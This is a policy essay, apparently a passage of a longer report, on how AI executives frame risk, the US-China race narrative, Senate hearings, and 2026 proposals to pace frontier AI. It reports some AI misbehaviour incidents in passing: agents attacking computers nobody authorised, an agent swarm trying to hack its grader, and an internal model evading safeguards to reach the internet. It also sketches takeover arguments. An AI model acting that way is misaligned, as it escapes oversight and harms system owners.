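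A warning that costs the speaker money should count for more. Coxon shows he is sincere by giving up his shares, but sincere people with inside knowledge can still misjudge what will happen in ten years. Marcus makes roughly this distinction when he trusts Coxon's account of what his colleagues think but not his warning of human extinction.

Some researchers with less at stake also think the danger is real. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning and now campaign about the danger. He calls both unaffiliated with big AI companies,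 though Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, shared the award but doesn't share their worry.

This is better evidence than an executive's essay, but it is still opinion. O'Sullivan would add that universities want the industry's money and that young researchers go where the prestige is. The answers also depend on the wording, as the 69-year gap in an earlier survey by Grace's group showed.

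Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. The usual argument that AI could take over is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal. In Jacobin, Seymour objects that a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat, and that theorists first use "goal" to describe a regular pattern in its behaviour and then treat the pattern as a cause. This is a proper objection because it addresses the argument rather than Anthropic's commercial motives, but it doesn't seem decisive. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it still defends the queen because doing so helps it win. Such patterns could become dangerous if a system behaved consistently enough over long enough periods.

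Experiments, which other people can repeat, can partly answer whether warnings of extinction are a sales pitch. Swoboda and colleagues describe one from 2022 in which Urbina and colleagues repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines to propose poisons instead. It generated thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. This result doesn't depend on any executive's sincerity. But it concerns misuse by people, and a list of molecules is far from being a weapon, let alone a cause of extinction.

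Incidents with AI agents are harder to use as evidence, because the public often hears of them first from the company that built the agent. Marx's suspicion is reasonable when that company is the only source, but much less so when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, as a Meta model did in the summer of 2026. The victim then has its own records and no reason to flatter Meta.

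## What happens when these framings reach lawmakers?

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was building tools that might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do so. The hearing was the first of six on the "Oversight of AI" that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six to see which ideas about AI the industry brought to the Senate and which of those the senators repeated.

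Leach chose early hearings because the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people have the most freedom to decide about a technology when it is new, before money and habit have fixed the choices. One of Winner's examples was a tomato harvester developed at the University of California. Its spread eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials, many people dismissed the opponents as enemies of progress. Leach looked for ideas that might lead people to dismiss critics of AI in the same way.

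### Who testified

Leach coded 15 hours of testimony from the hearings by statement, marking passages of one to six lines, then sorted the passages into themes and wrote notes on the understandings of AI that witnesses and senators shared. This method can show that an idea was present, but Leach doesn't count how often each idea came up, so readers have to take Leach's word that an idea came up "frequently."

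Leach's abstract says that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", which is too strong. The paper says that 21 people testified, but later that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants. The appendix confirms the total of 21. It labels eight of them only "Tech Industry", gives three more that label along with another, and lists two who used to work in the industry, so at most 13 could count as industry representatives. The five with a second label or a former industry job include Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, who hardly speak for the companies.

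The list does support a narrower complaint, that nobody on it represents a trade union, although senators talked a good deal about jobs. At the July 2023 hearing, it was a senator, Josh Hawley, who raised the treatment of Kenyan workers who had screened violent and abusive text for ChatGPT, some for as little as $1.46 an hour.

### Three shared ideas

Leach finds that industry witnesses put forward, and senators took up, three ideas about AI: that its benefits will be enormous, that it is inevitable, and that American AI serves the nation's interests and values.

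William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that his company's advances would "revolutionize" fields from health care to climate. Senator Cory Booker said now was the best time in history to be alive, thanks to technology and innovation. Leach argues that such confidence makes almost any harm seem worth accepting. Academics contributed to this confidence too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the whole American stock market. In the hearing, though, he immediately cited Alan Turing's warning that we should expect such machines to take control.

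According to Leach, senators often repeated the industry's promises without its caveats. In July, for example, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, put curing cancer first on his list of AI's "enormously productive uses," without Altman's caveat about current systems.

The official transcripts weaken the example. Leach's quotation stops partway through Blumenthal's sentence, which continues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, "there are a vast variety of potentially productive uses". So Blumenthal kept a hedge, though a vaguer one than Altman's. He also can't have got the idea from Altman's testimony, because he referred to "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening statement at the May hearing, before Altman had spoken (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

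The idea may still have come from the industry by another route. Senator Dick Durbin, who also spoke before Altman, said he had "heard of" AI's enormous potential and gave the example of turning a website sketched on a napkin into working code. OpenAI had demonstrated something very similar when it launched GPT-4 two months earlier. Product launches may have shaped what senators believed at least as much as testimony did.

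On inevitability, Leach pairs the executive Dally's "The AI genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Booker's remark that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". The wording is similar, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so if either man borrowed the metaphor from the other, Dally borrowed it from Booker.

Blumenthal thought nobody could stop AI. He called its development "an inexorable flow" and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that he had also given up on legislation that would meaningfully shape the technology, but the transcript contradicts this. At the same hearing, Blumenthal asked for "real laws, enforceable laws" and proposed a new agency, outside testing, legal limits on certain uses, and licences like those Altman had suggested in May. He compared AI to the Gold Rush to complain that there were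 too few law enforcers. His belief that AI was inevitable led him to reject a pause, but it also made him want rules sooner.

Leach calls the idea about the national interest *AI nationalism*. In his opening statement in May, Altman said that powerful AI had to be developed with democratic values in mind, and that American leadership was therefore "critical". Later in the hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried that China was making its AI reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wondered how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Here the order is at least consistent with Altman having influenced Coons, although Hawley had brought up China before Altman spoke.

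Leach also connects this idea with a preference for light regulation. Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia AI, did warn senators against copying China's state-driven rules and contrasted them with America's market-driven tradition. But Leach introduces the theme with Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place", and Klobuchar was talking about guardrails that would keep the United States from having to defer to other countries' rules.

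### From testimony to law

Similar language from witnesses and senators can't show that the witnesses changed senators' minds. Both may have picked up the same phrases from the news, and the senators chose whom to invite. Blumenthal said in July that people in Connecticut and around the country kept describing AI to him as "scary", so executives were not his only source. To detect influence, a researcher would have to compare what senators said before and after the hearings and then follow their votes and bills, which Leach's study doesn't do.

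The July transcript contains one direct link between testimony and a bill. Blumenthal said witnesses had told the senators that AI companies should not be protected by Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. He said that "based on that feedback" he and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill, which never became law, would have made it easier to sue AI companies, so in this case testimony pushed the senators towards stricter rules.

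Research on privacy has traced the industry's ideas further into policy. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives described privacy as users' control over their own data at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. Waldman also found that guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, often deferred to the industry's own best practices. An official document that adopts the industry's standards is better evidence of influence than a senator's use of the same metaphor as executives.

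Some of the clearest evidence on AI comes from Europe. In June 2023 Time magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had argued to European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The text of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that month omitted earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter obligations, so the change can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. Researchers could study American bills in the same way, by comparing drafts with what companies asked for.

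### How OpenAI makes AGI seem unavoidable

Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*, a short conference paper, look at one company across many settings. They analysed 44 texts by and about OpenAI, including blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, lawsuits, magazine articles and podcasts such as *The Joe Rogan Experience*. They conclude that OpenAI's leaders want people to see the company as both AGI's creator and its gatekeeper, and they identify four themes that serve this aim:

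- *National security*: a new cold war between China and the Western democracies threatens the United States.
- *Freedom and openness*: Silicon Valley's traditional ideals stand against the danger of superintelligence.
- *Neutral infrastructure*: a company that began as a non-profit will provide the base for a free-market future, although it manages that base and charges for it.
- *Global problems*: AI and AGI are part of every solution.

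The themes don't fit together especially well, and the authors call them a "grab bag of contradictory ideas", but they share a pattern of argument. OpenAI describes a bad outcome that is coming anyway, then offers itself as the way to avoid it. In January 2025, for example, the company claimed that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI, and that any of it the United States failed to attract would flow to projects backed by China. A reader who accepts this has to choose between American projects and Chinese-backed ones, without the option of building neither.

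The paper's main example is a 2023 blog post in which Altman and two colleagues argued that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year, that more and more people are building it, and that stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime". Nieborg and his co-authors object that a claim of inevitability would require knowing every possible course of action, which nobody can do. Few forecasts of any kind would meet that standard.

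Checking the post's premises is more useful. Matching last year's model does tend to get cheaper, but building the most advanced model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. At the July 2023 hearing, Bengio said that very few companies could train the largest models and that governments could therefore act there. Amodei told Hawley that there were many more bottlenecks in chips and chip-making equipment than in software. When Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, he was talking about algorithms and software, which, unlike the chips his company sells, anyone can send around the world "at the press of a button".

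The paper has other weaknesses. It doesn't explain how the 44 texts were chosen or analysed, and it combines OpenAI's own words with what journalists wrote about the company. *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2025) uses a much larger collection, of more than 1,200 pieces of digital content. It traces AI's ideological roots to colonial and eugenic practices, but we can't tell from an idea's origins whether governments could stop AI.

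### The race with China

Leach points out that executives describe AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict regulation would hold it back. The idea of a race with China makes these claims compatible: if AI is going to arrive whatever Americans do, it could still arrive in China first.

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post article from July 2024, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. He also wanted the United States to keep talking to China, which is in some tension with such a stark choice.

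In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The allies would secure their supply chains, build quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would then use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported their strategy (the carrot). Amodei hoped even the adversaries would eventually choose those benefits over competing with a stronger opponent.

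Executives had used China in this way for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. It also repeats a New Yorker story that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

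Companies that agree on the need to beat China disagree about how to do it. The first two columns below follow Transformer's account. The third is an inference from each company's business.

| Who | What beating China requires | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Chinese competitors with less computing power |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | A larger market for its chips |
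| OpenAI | More data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Cheaper resources and a very large customer |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models | Lower costs for the AI companies it invests in |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts |

Politicians who accept that America must win the AI race can still disagree about whether to sell chips to China. The Biden administration restricted those sales. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is an argument for exporting more. At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei used the race as a reason for regulation. He said that controlling the supply of chips would give America "enough breathing room" to set rigorous standards for its own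 companies.

In May 2025, a Senate hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman and three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift in posture for some of them. Fortune (2025) observed that the occasion suited Altman because OpenAI had announced plans the day before to expand its data-centre project to other countries. The title of Munis (2026), *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, suggests that the same adversary still united executives and lawmakers at a forum in Washington in March 2026.

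### Did Silicon Valley sell the idea to Washington?

The export controls of October 2022 are the best case for thinking that these framings influence policy. In 2021 a national commission on AI called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and other industry figures helped to run it. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the 2022 controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington's concern shifted in those years from the misuse of advanced AI by anyone to slowing China in particular.

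But the government had its own reasons for the controls, which it issued before ChatGPT existed and justified mainly by China's military modernisation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that the framing owes most to state actors and policy commentators treating AI as a matter of national security (*securitisation*), which implies that Washington needed little persuading.

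In later cases, it is just as hard to tell whether the rhetoric influenced policy. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, and the plan opens with a declaration of a race for global dominance. It speeds up data centre construction, as OpenAI had asked, but it doesn't loosen copyright law. In California, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". But Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

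### Is the race real?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge has made the fullest case against the framing. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, he calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *Decisive strategic advantage* means a lead so great that whoever gets it could dominate everyone else for good. He thinks the fiction is dangerous partly because it could come true if enough people act on it.

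He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and its leaders haven't made it a national target. They want businesses to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Transformer, whose author is working on a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. It also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

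This is good evidence of China's declared policy, but the case that the race is real doesn't depend on that policy. Several Chinese chief executives, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI, and their models are not far behind. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and probably able to follow closely if an American laboratory built superintelligence. These developers may also be spending less because they can't buy the chips they need. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, and that bans on advanced chips were. If so, China's modest spending partly results from the American controls and doesn't prove a lack of ambition.

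A government's intentions can also change faster than it can build data centres. One that wants AI only for its factories this year could decide next year that it wants AGI, and an American president would be reckless to rule that out. AI can also matter in a war without reaching AGI. Russell told the senators in July 2023 that America had "slightly overstated" the threat from China, but he said about 40 of the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups had state security as their main customer. Graylin, a critic of Washington's strategy, too accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition is real.

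The weakest part of the race story is the idea that the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just four years, and according to the Lowy Institute piece, it probably could not keep superintelligence to itself for long unless the advantage were immediately decisive. The advantage might be decisive if the first system could rapidly improve itself or disable a rival's computers, but nobody knows. A policy that makes sense only if the first country wins permanently is therefore a large gamble.

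Even if the race is real, whether the United States would lose it by regulating depends on how legislators write the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories lead by nine months and a law makes every new model wait two months for safety tests. If the laboratories can work on the next model during the tests, each release comes two months late, and the lead falls to seven months and stays there. If they have to stop work during the tests, they lose another two months with every model, and the lead is gone by the fifth. Chinese developers who learn from American releases would also have to wait longer for them.

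The United States may also be partly responsible for the race. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls provoke China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, Transformer reports, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

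### The talks of September and November 2026

The two governments have since begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

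These talks are evidence against the claim that China would never discuss restraint, which American companies have used to argue that rules at home are pointless. They don't show that the race was a fiction, because governments have most reason to negotiate when they are competing. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while both were still building them.

Officials can change their language quickly. Earlier in 2026, according to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation except the United States set the global standard. In November, Voice of America reported, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions that agreement, so Bessent's account is the only public evidence of it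 so far.

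## How should executives' calls for regulation and a slower pace be read?

AI executives have quickly changed what they ask of governments. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself, and audits by independent experts. Two years later he told another Senate committee that a European-style system, in which companies need government approval before releasing a model, would be disastrous.

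A licence for a company isn't quite the same as a permit for each product, so the two positions don't directly contradict each other. But an agency that can withdraw a licence over failed safety tests has to see the results at some point, and it would be odd for it to wait until the public was already using the model. Altman's position had changed, and so had the government's, because Trump had replaced Biden and wanted AI built faster.

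Altman kept asking for oversight, but of a more distant kind. In November 2025, according to Business Today (2025), he called for states and leading developers to coordinate on countering bioterrorism and managing self-improving systems. Three months later, in New Delhi, he asked for a global body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), an idea he had floated in 2023. Governments would need years to negotiate such a body, and OpenAI would give up nothing in the meantime, whereas a domestic approval rule could have delayed its next model.

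Amodei has been more consistent. He asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and was still asking in June 2026, when he complained that politics moves too slowly. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September he asked the industry itself to slow down.

### The September call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage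 was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Readers can check this prediction too, between March and September 2027.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

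His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

According to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all agreed with the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang dissented. Agreeing with an essay commits an executive to very little. The reception in Washington was poor. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told CBS News that safety was the developers' job and that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also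 asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, thought this question exposed the companies.

A single company doesn't need permission to slow down, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) rejects this argument in its summary: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Companies therefore have a good answer to Sacks's question when they want to slow down together, but not when one of them could slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training on their own that autumn. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that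 OpenAI's delay came in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

### A draft law and a fourteen-day experiment

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. By Parekh's account it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it has five parts:

- *Risk assessment*: a company would assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
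- *Testing*: the government, or testers it licenses, would examine models and could block both their release and internal training.
- *Embedded evaluators*: outsiders would work inside the laboratories, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- *A speed limit*: a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- *Pacing*: past certain thresholds of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

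The testing rule goes further than the pre-release approval that Altman opposed in 2025, because testers could also stop a model that would never be released to customers. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

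He also announced Anthropic's own measures. It had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January at the earliest. It had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved. It would also adopt a 14-day waiting period of its own.

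The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out how far the wait Anthropic offers falls short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor at once. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

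We can estimate how much time a wait would gain. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as it would be without that model, a company that waits loses this much progress:

delay = wait × (1 − 1/k)

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and now has staff inside Anthropic, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI doubles the speed of progress (*k* = 2), a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days. Over six generations of models, the number Häggström uses for illustration, the delay adds up to six weeks. The proposed legal wait would add six to nine months of delay. Both figures are too high, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait.

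Neither wait would by itself supply the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September would make the difference. The legal version could come close if new models began to do most of the research. With *k* at 10, six waits would delay progress by 11 to 16 months under the legal version, but by less than three months under the 14-day version. An advantage of a speed limit is therefore that it gains the most time in the situation Amodei fears most.

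### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want laboratories to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. The education writer Stephen Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because road speed limits have also risen and drivers still have to obey them. But drivers don't set speed limits, whereas the laboratories would agree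 on these limits themselves.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who made the case for *perplexity* in an essay on 22 November. During pretraining, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each fragment of text that could come next. If it always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Laboratories usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call *loss*:

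loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct fragment)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI has tracked this number since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Models began to resolve open problems in mathematics when it had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%. Because so much progress took place within this narrow range, a limit on the loss would need to be precise to at least two decimal places.

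Perplexity has advantages as a measure. Models eventually get nearly everything right on an ordinary test, but perplexity usually still has room to fall. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in efficiency, as a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, which it keeps out of training so that a model can't have memorised the answers. Pachocki admits that publishing the results gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

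Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in its second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, when developers reward it for good results. A company can also shift the number by changing its mix of training data or the format of the test. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

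His evidence for the first objection is mostly the scores of OpenAI's own models on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists these scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is much more capable because of its later training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the capability index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. A rival might dispute the exact scores because Anthropic built the index, but hardly anyone who used these models would deny that o1 reasons better than GPT-4o.

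The two companies' losses aren't comparable either, since each company measures loss on its own code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. A neutral body could fix this by testing every company's models on a secret collection of text, but that wouldn't help with reinforcement learning. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including how well a model evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

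Altman and Brockman also want to limit AI relative to people, and perplexity doesn't measure how AI compares with them. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were already worse at predicting the next fragment of text than quite small language models, which were not superintelligent. Someone would still have to decide, on other grounds, which level of perplexity counts as "too far beyond us".

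### Concern, capture or reputation?

The most charitable reading is that the executives are asking for rules because they are frightened. Amodei's early warnings make this plausible in his case, though fear doesn't make his remedy right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the draft law but argues that Amodei has to believe good management can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's place in the race.

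Sacks instead called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, in Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge also comes from the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

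Companies that want to capture regulation typically ask for a single national law that overrides stricter local ones, and for protection from lawsuits if they comply. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability. His plan would also exempt small companies. These terms make it harder to read the plan as simply an attempt to keep out competition.

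A subtler version of the charge holds despite them. If every company has to slow down, the leader stays ahead, and Anthropic is arguably the leader. A challenger would also face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up. In the September essay, Amodei said one benefit of coordinated pacing was that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may well be right that companies will accept only this kind of slowdown, but it is also the kind an incumbent would want.

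The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses that the September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarks that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. A reputation for caution could help a company sell itself to nervous investors, but the November essay came after the shares had started trading, so it can't have been advertising for the sale.

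The listing provides a first look at how the market reacts to such announcements. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened on 30 November. Investors may like caution, but the rise could also reflect a recovery from the week before, when the shares had dipped below their initial price of $83, or weekend rumours that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading can't separate these causes, and suggests only that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

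If the executives hoped to win over officials, they had little success at first. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described them as becoming "a monumental political liability". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) points out that their prospects may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress.

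Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and that no incident forced the training delay. OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

### Judging the commitment instead of the motive

We can set motive aside and judge how much weight to give an executive's commitment by asking whether it binds him, whether it requires him to give something up, whether outsiders can check it, and whether it holds if his rivals refuse to join. Whether a proposed law is a good one is a separate question, since a selfish company can still propose a sensible rule.

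| Proposal | Binds the speaker? | Costs him something? | Outside checking? | Holds if rivals refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing agency, 2023 | Only if Congress acts | Yes, but rivals would pay too | Yes | No, he later opposed prior approval |
| Amodei's draft law | Only if Congress acts | Yes, but rivals would pay too | Yes, with power to block | Yes for American rivals, if enacted |
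| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, as an experiment | A week of progress at most | Possible, through METR | Yes, so far |
| Anthropic's training delay | Yes, until January | At least six weeks | Possible, through METR | Yes, so far |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Not until laboratories adopt them | Depends on the limits | None named | Unclear |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Little | Auditors whom the companies hire | Untested |
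| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Yes | Some secrecy | Yes | Yes, it began alone |

Of these measures, the training delay involves the greatest sacrifice for the company. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He argues that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's pause in September would rank about as high, although it followed a security failure and the account of what OpenAI gave up comes from the company itself.

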